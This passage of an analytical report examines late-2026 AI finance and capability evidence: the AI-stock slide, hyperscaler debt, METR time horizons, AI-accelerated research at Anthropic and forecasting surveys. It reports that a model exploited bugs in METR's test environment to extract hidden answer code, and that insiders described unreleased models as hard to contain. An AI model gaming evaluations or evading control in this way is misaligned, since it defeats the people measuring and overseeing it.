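| 20 November | 22,618 | −5.3% | 18% |
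| 4 December | 24,187 | −2.4% | 12% |

The figure for 20 November comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), and the one for 4 December from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). The index had regained about 7% in two weeks, despite another bad day on 4 December.

Other accounts of the slide mostly agree. The news agency 财联社's *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 10.02% over the week to 20 November. Croucher calls this the steepest weekly drop since 2020, while Xinhua's reporter calls it the steepest since April 2025. The index also lost about 10% in the first week of that April, so the two drops are nearly equal. Some figures for 5 November differ because Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) appeared before trading ended, when the chipmaker AMD was down 15%. AMD closed down 17.3%.

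Chip shares fell further than the market. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was down as much as 11.2% during trading on 5 November and lost another 6.4% on 4 December. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading AI systems, lost 46% of its value in the seven weeks to 20 November. But its share price was a poor gauge of demand for AI that autumn, because the company also had problems of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him on the 23rd. US regulators were reportedly examining Nvidia's accounts, and in December the company disclosed serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

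This counts as a crash for the firms that rent out AI computing power, often called neoclouds. By 5 November the shares of CoreWeave and Nebius had fallen by half or more in a month. But for the Nasdaq, a loss of 12% or even 18% is small beside the 78% of 2000–02. Sharp falls had also reversed before. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) describes a slump in July, three months before the Nasdaq's record. 财联社 quotes a trading executive who counts 15 market corrections (falls of at least 10% from a peak) since 1983, of which only five became bear markets (falls of at least 20%).

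OpenAI's sales are more direct evidence about AI as a business. By the end of November its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal expectation for the fourth quarter. 每日经济新闻 reported that people familiar with the matter largely blamed a lukewarm response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. On the day this news helped push the market down, shares in its rival Anthropic rose more than 4% to a record. OpenAI's flat revenue therefore looks more like a problem at the company than a general loss of interest in AI, though Anthropic had been listed for only about two weeks and a share price is weak evidence of current sales.

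### Debt and the central banks

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. For years the largest American cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, had so much of it that they could pay for data centres from their own earnings. But in the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative for the first time since the company went public in 2004, according to *AI支出暴增拖累科技巨头自由现金流 2026年或转负* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Amazon's was already negative over the previous twelve months, and Phillips (2026) reported in October, in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, that Meta's had also turned negative. Microsoft's was still clearly positive in the summer.

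Bank analysts cited by 中财网 expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend about $860 billion on capital projects in 2026 and nearly $1.2 trillion in 2027. They also expected the companies' combined free cash flow to fall from $180 billion in 2025 to minus $64 billion in 2026. The cause was heavy investment rather than falling sales. The companies can sustain this spending for as long as lenders trust them, so the boom depends more on outside confidence than it did in 2024.

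In the foreword to the European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, writes that share valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker lends money to a customer who spends it on the chipmaker's products. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence of what the customer would have bought with money from another source.

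ECB economists also worry about debt that investors can't easily see. A hyperscaler promises to rent a data centre for many years, and the owner borrows against the promised rent. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports the ECB's estimate that eight large technology companies had over $4 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. The US Federal Reserve, using another method, counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. If earnings disappoint, these obligations will still move onto the balance sheets as the data centres open, and the companies' credit ratings could fall just when they need to borrow.

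The Bank of England then warned on 26 November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before.

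None of these warnings was a forecast of collapse. The Bank also found that spillovers between markets had so far been limited, and the ECB accepted that hyperscalers' earnings had broadly kept up with expectations. The warnings describe how far the damage would spread if something went wrong, but they give no date and little indication of whether AI systems will improve. The Bank counted growing AI capabilities as a separate source of risk, through cyberattacks and failures in shared systems.

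The evidence that a funding drought had already begun is mixed. *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) cites a tracking website whose figures for worldwide AI funding fell from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103 billion in the third. However, three quarters are weak evidence of a trend, because one or two enormous deals can dominate a quarter. Borrowing, meanwhile, grew. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026) summarises Federal Reserve figures that put debt issued for advanced computing at over $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. Funding had become more expensive for weak borrowers but was still plentiful.

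### Sales and adoption

Nvidia's quarterly revenue, reported in November, was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, which suggests that the industry was not short of funding. But the quarter had already ended, and buyers place large orders well in advance. Some of the revenue also came from spending that Nvidia itself supported. According to Minevich, the company had guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease obligations on an Ohio data centre campus built for OpenAI.

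Cloud sales are better evidence, because more of the buyers are outside the group of companies that finance one another. Alphabet's cloud business was growing by 82% a year in the summer, and customers had committed to spend about $2.3 trillion with the four hyperscalers. *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Murugaboopathy and Dogra, 2026) also found that the hyperscalers were starting to show returns on their AI investments. The $2.3 trillion needs the most caution. Minevich describes AI developers, some partly owned by cloud providers, as committing billions to those same providers, and developers that run out of money can't meet those commitments.

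Surveys of adoption need similar care. The US Census Bureau asks a broad sample of businesses whether they use AI. McKinsey, a consultancy, also asks companies whether AI has affected their profits. A firm may use AI for years before it affects profits, so usage can spread quickly while the returns investors are waiting for arrive slowly, as happened with electricity in factories.

Slow adoption is a danger to the boom because debt payments fall due whether or not demand has arrived. A company that borrowed to build for the demand it expected in 2028 has to pay interest that year even if the demand comes in 2032. The ECB warns that a debt-funded boom may end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy.

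### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, has tried to connect the technology with the finance. Around the turn of 2025–26 he predicted that 2026 would probably be the year in which the boom fell apart. His argument runs as follows:

1. Large language models lack world models, and a system without a world model can't be reliable.
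2. Systems that aren't reliable can earn only limited profits.
3. Once investors fully appreciate this, the boom will unwind.

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can consult and update. Marcus thinks language models' errors result from their design and that further investment won't remove them. He doesn't expect language models to disappear.

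The first premise, the technical one, is too strong as stated. Users can get reliable results from a language model, whatever happens inside it, when they have a reliable way to check its output. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since the checking software would have rejected any wrong step. Programmers can check code less perfectly by running tests. Marcus has a better case in work such as legal advice or negotiation, where checking an answer may take an expert as long as producing it. Even there, reliability is a matter of degree, and a system that fails once in a hundred tasks has a different market from one that fails once in ten.

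Premise 2 leaves out how much mistakes cost. Employers make money from fallible people because they arrange the work so that someone catches the costly errors. An unreliable system is likewise profitable if it saves more than the checking and the remaining errors cost, which is true of many uses but not all.

A stronger version of the premise doesn't depend on reliability. Investors need profits large enough to justify the sums they have put in. The ECB cites forecasts that the biggest American technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion on capital projects by 2030. A 10% annual return on that would be $550 billion, eleven times OpenAI's annualised revenue, before the cost of replacing old chips. This overstates the hurdle, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI, but it gives an idea of the scale. Even excellent AI might not earn that much if competing firms sold similar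 models and drove down the price.

Investors and analysts disagree about how much AI has to achieve to justify the spending on it. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia has argued that only AGI would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans replies that the oil and gas industry spends some $600 billion a year, and that AI could justify its investment by changing advertising, search and software. His comparison is already dated, since four companies alone were on course to spend more than that in 2026. It also leaves open whether AI will earn as steadily as oil.

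As for premise 3, investors can lose faith in some companies and not in others. Microsoft can absorb years of poor returns much more easily than CoreWeave can. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 passed 16% in October, a sign that lenders saw a serious risk of default, even though Nvidia had agreed to buy the computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell. If many such firms failed, it would be a crash for their shareholders and creditors, but the hyperscalers might end up owning more of the industry.

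Marcus was partly right about 2026. AI shares fell heavily and financing came under strain, but investors mostly blamed interest rates, opposition to data centres, high valuations and the turmoil at Nvidia. OpenAI's flat revenue comes closest to supporting his technical explanation, since customers were unimpressed by a model, but one company's weak product doesn't show that all AI companies face the same limit. The financial part of his case has much stronger support than the technical part and doesn't depend on it.

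### From a crash to slower progress

Even a crash with purely financial causes could slow AI development, first by making borrowing more expensive. Developers then cancel or postpone the data centres with the weakest prospects. On 5 November, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record at a time when interest rates on US government bonds were already close to 5%.

Data centres take years to build, so the shortage would appear later. UBS analysts estimated in November that pauses in construction, which investors feared after the Democrats' election victory, could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. A lack of finance could have a similar effect. AI companies would still have more compute in 2028 than in 2026, but it would have grown more slowly.

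When compute grows more slowly, companies have less of it for training new models and for the experiments researchers use to find better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combined both effects in one model and estimated the resulting delay in AI progress.

They measure ability by the time horizon, a metric from the research group METR. METR gives AI agents software tasks and compares the results with how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months.

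The model starts from two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

The second describes how algorithms improve when researchers spend compute E on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ expresses how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the algorithms get better. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Both inputs to the horizon now grow in line with total compute, which gives

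growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and the doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

Rough values in an appendix to the paper imply that c is about 0.89. With those values, ten times as much compute would lengthen the horizon 2.8 times if algorithms stood still, and 7.7 times if the extra experiments also improved them. Better algorithms would therefore contribute a further factor of about 2.75, nearly as much as training does directly, so a crash that cut only the experiments would still do considerable damage.

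*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, provides numbers for an example. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At 218 days per doubling, AI would reach a month-long horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If compute grew half as fast from the start, it would take 9.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this forecast, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued. The delay grows to seven years at 80% reliability, because AI reaches that harder milestone later and more of the progress towards it takes place during the slowdown.

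The empirical support for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons increased with compute roughly as predicted, but the gains seemed to level off slightly at the highest levels of compute. If returns do diminish, the delays grow, from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Adding human researchers as a second input changes the results little, with halved compute growth reducing horizon growth by about 45%.

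A more serious limitation is that the model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so effectively that progress accelerates without more compute. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Those automated researchers would still have to wait for compute if experiments remain the bottleneck, but if the bottleneck is good ideas, a crash would matter much less than these figures suggest.

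OpenAI's projection was also a plan for continued growth, and its slowdown never ends. A crash would come sooner and might pass. In the simple version of the model, the delay equals the length of the slowdown multiplied by the share of growth lost. As a hypothetical example, if a crash halved the growth of compute for two years before the old rate returned, every later milestone would come one year late. If compute stopped growing for three years, the milestones would come three years late. Even a one-year delay would help a steward preparing a law that takes three years, but it is much shorter than the decades that "winter" brings to mind.

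### What could soften the effect

Better algorithms are the most familiar reason to expect a smaller delay. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 each year, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 37. Kwa and colleagues also expected that limits on compute would slow AI agents somewhat and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. But algorithmic progress needs experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model the same shortage of compute slows it down. It can do much to offset the shortage only if researchers learn more from each experiment or shift compute to experiments from other uses, such as serving customers.

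Installed chips keep working after their owner's share price collapses. If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its creditors will want to sell or rent out the machines, and some researchers may then get compute more cheaply than during the boom. Old chips can maintain the existing level of compute for some years, but not the growth in compute that the time horizon has depended on.

Governments could step in, as they did in the 1980s when they feared falling behind Japan. The rivalry between the United States and China gives them a similar motive now. But DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on Strategic Computing, and the four largest cloud companies were on course to spend that much every ten or eleven hours in 2026. A government could fund a large national project or keep a few strategically important firms alive, but replacing private investment on this scale would be far harder, particularly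 in a downturn that began with expensive credit. The Bank of England warned in the same November report that rising public debt was already reducing governments' ability to respond to future shocks.

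## What counts as a breakthrough: the case that large advances are near

A crash could delay AI by slowing the growth of compute, but in late 2026 there was also evidence that progress was speeding up. People who think large advances are near tend to call each new result a breakthrough. Here the word means an advance that changes what AI can do enough to change what stewards should do. To apply this definition, a steward has to name a decision that should change because of the advance. The same advance can therefore be a breakthrough for some stewards and not for others.

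Record scores rarely pass this test on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. It is hard to name a decision that any single record along the way should have changed, but the overall improvement mattered to anyone who pays for research.

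A steady trend can also cross a threshold, as when AI agents first finished tasks that take people a full working day. Anyone who followed the trend could have predicted this, and eight hours has no special significance in itself. The crossing matters if someone chose that threshold because a decision depends on it. New methods can take decades to matter outside the laboratory. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published their method for training layered networks in 1986, but systems built on it created little work for regulators until the 2010s.

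### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). If so, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

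In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude raised a known lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote that the problem was no closer to being solved than it had been a week earlier. The proof came out three months later. Both statements may have been right about the August techniques, but they didn't help predict when a proof would come, because it could come from other work.

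Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, had spent months repeatedly guiding Claude with his own expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this in Quanta Magazine with the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he published only a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

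The Lean and Mathlib communities had to check that the proof had no faulty steps and that it proved the hypothesis itself, not just a similar statement. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Two of the programs that then checked the proof have themselves been formally proven never to accept a false proof. These checks don't explain why the hypothesis is true, and Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

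The theorem itself doesn't change any decisions for most stewards. The most common worry was that it would break the encryption that protects banks and websites. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, an unsigned fact check from plusbeauxjours, rates that worry as overstated. Attackers could always have assumed the hypothesis was true and used any method that relied on it, and a proof doesn't make those methods run faster. The proof was a breakthrough for universities and mathematics funders, because they now have to decide what to train young mathematicians for and whether to reward a proof that nobody has read.

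The ability behind the proof matters to more people than the proof itself. With an expert's help, Claude sustained a very long argument in a field where software rejects every wrong step. The same approach might work wherever a computer can easily check success. Finding software flaws fits this description because an attack on a test system either works or fails, so the proof gives governments some reason to test new models more rigorously for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The proof is weak evidence about attacks on a defended network, where a failed attempt can alert the defender. It is even weaker evidence about biological weapons, because laboratory work is slow and a computer can't check most of the results.

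A smaller event on the same day did not involve formal checking. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, readers had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. This is one anecdote, but refereeing a long argument in ordinary mathematical prose is closer to everyday research than writing Lean is.

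### How long a task AI agents can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group calculates the time horizons that Whitfill and colleagues used. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

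P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives one half. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length at which the curve passes 80%. METR (2026) cautions that the two figures aren't independent, because both come from the same two parameters.

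| Model, in order of release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond reliable measurement |

The first three rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new set, the longest horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards and every 89 days from 2024. On the old set, the doubling times were 165 and 109 days. Growth since 2023 therefore looks faster on both sets than the seven-month doubling time for the whole period since 2019, though the most recent trend depends on only a few models.

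Even forecasters who knew the trend well underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median guess of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In February, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was already estimated at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but by early March she had concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

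She was right to be wary of it, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

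Two statistical re-analyses help show which parts of the measure are reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the progress since 2025 more impressive than it looks on the chart.

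METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks, including some open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

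Ordinary jobs are messier than METR's tasks and depend on knowledge of earlier conversations and decisions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A steward who takes a 16-hour horizon to mean that AI can do two days of their staff's work would greatly overestimate what it can do.

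The gap matters less for timing if it stays the same size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings at 131 days each, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 1.8 years. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company is not enough to settle this. If the gap does keep growing, the benchmark trend will be a poor basis for predicting when real jobs will be automated.

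### AI research done by AI

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on Claude models' ratings of Claude's work. A constant bias in those ratings could make the level too high but would not easily produce such a large rise in six months, though a change in the rating model or in how the company recorded work might. Claude's share of the important ideas could also differ greatly from the share of the work it led.

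Asking employees isn't obviously better. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample and the wording of the questions were both problems, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.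 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

The estimate is sensitive to how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models were close to the top of many of its benchmarks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check part of the conclusion.

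A twofold speed-up in AI research matters because Anthropic had tied a safety commitment to it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if automation is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it might imminently meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

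The answer depends partly on how one reads the rule. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. A strict reading requires AI alone to double the rate, while a looser one accepts a total near two if AI causes most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. By the definition used here, this is the best candidate for a recent breakthrough. It changes what one developer has promised to do and gives governments a reason to examine what happens inside AI companies instead of waiting for products.

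### Stronger models behind closed doors

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report relied largely on insiders and gave outsiders no way to measure how much more powerful the unreleased models were.

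There is independent evidence of some gap between public and unreleased models. METR (2026) had evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before its release, and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress in public models alone can still be seen as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but that unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

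Responding to the Axios report, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company can use such a model for its own research, which could produce the next large advance. A steward who watches only product launches would learn about that advance late.

### The feedback argument

The case for very fast change in the near future rests mainly on a feedback loop:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
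2. Faster research produces better AI sooner.
3. Better AI speeds up research further.
4. So progress accelerates.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI R&D compresses years of progress into months. Mowshowitz points out that naively extrapolating the current acceleration puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Cotra says the same of superintelligence, provided that the acceleration compounds.

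The first premise now has some experimental support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study was a pilot with a single task on which success is easy to measure. It compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI.

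Research also includes work that AI speeds up much less, such as choosing a question or waiting for a training run to finish. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does three quarters of a project's work ten times faster, the whole project goes about three times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than four times faster, because the other quarter would take as long as before. Human judgement is probably part of that quarter for now, given that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. But AI's share of the work could grow. A system that learned to choose good experiments would raise the fourfold limit, and this would be a breakthrough even if no benchmark measured it.

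Compute limits the second premise. A team that writes code in an hour instead of a week still needs chips for its experiments, and large training runs take weeks or months whoever designs them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement assumes a pace limited only by compute. So far the limit doesn't seem to have held Anthropic back, since progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other researchers can't check this finding.

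Premise 3 is the crux, because a one-off speed-up is not an acceleration that feeds itself. If AI doubles the pace of research and then stays equally useful, progress continues at twice the old speed, which is fast but steady. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress shows what more would take. In it, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is the compute spent on experiments and β reflects how much harder improvements become to find. Now suppose that better AI gets more out of each experiment, so that E in effect grows with A^γ. The growth rate becomes proportional to

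A^(γλ − β)

and it rises over time only if γλ is greater than β. In words, each improvement has to help research by more than it uses up the easy discoveries. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if β is larger, it slows down unless companies keep adding compute.

METR's estimate that progress has doubled supports premises 1 and 2, but only measurements over several generations of models could show which side of this line AI research is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a middle course that Anthropic also considers possible, in which AI does most of the development while people still choose the direction. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 100,000. Stewards would have to respond to that world even if the loop never closed.

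### Reasons to expect less

Many of current AI's failures are on tasks that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slight variation of a question.

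This is a real weakness for anyone who wants to leave an AI system unsupervised, but it is less informative about the next advance in AI research. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, whereas AI research consists largely of text and code, where more reasoning helped the models far more. Because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions, 86% is also not an estimate of reliability in ordinary use.

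*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) is more relevant. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is evidence against the idea that the best public models can already replace researchers. But the first premise only requires that models make researchers much faster. They could still do that, because a draft that falls short of the standard may save a researcher a day of work.

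In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom included, and calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". His findings are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They don't rule out a large advance next year, because an AI company could automate much of its own research before any effect appeared in national statistics.

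Slow economic effects wouldn't necessarily give the people overseeing AI more time. In the paper The Next Web describes, Anthropic observes that even self-improving AI could not make elections happen sooner or find out early what a drug does over decades of use. Legislation and doctoral training are similarly hard to speed up. If the feedback argument is right, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner, while many of the safeguards will take as long as before.

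## Forecasts as probabilities: what a timeline says and how it should change

Anyone planning a safeguard has to weigh the case for an AI downturn against the case for a large advance. A forecaster can give them a single year, usually a median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Planners can rarely act on a median alone, because it doesn't show how soon the event might come or how long the wait might be.

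In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His median is therefore before 2030, but he also gives a one-in-five chance that it will take more than eight years. A minister who heard only "before 2030" might cancel a research programme that would be very useful if the wait were that long.

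A single year is also hard to score. If someone predicts AGI in 2029 and it doesn't arrive, nobody can tell whether the reasoning was poor or the forecaster was unlucky. Probabilities allow a fairer test over many forecasts, since about one in five of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen. AGI can arrive only once, so this test needs predictions about smaller steps toward it. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but had to work out what would count as success and what progress people should see before then.

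### Surveys of AI researchers

The survey by Grace and colleagues is still the best-known source of AGI dates, but its respondents answered in 2023, before most of the progress described so far. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. The combined curve gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For full automation of labour, the 50% date was 2116, which was 48 years earlier than before.

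These two medians are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation, which the survey defines without regard to adoption, should therefore come no later than 2047. But different people answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the two dates. Those asked about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, and this may have led them to give later dates.

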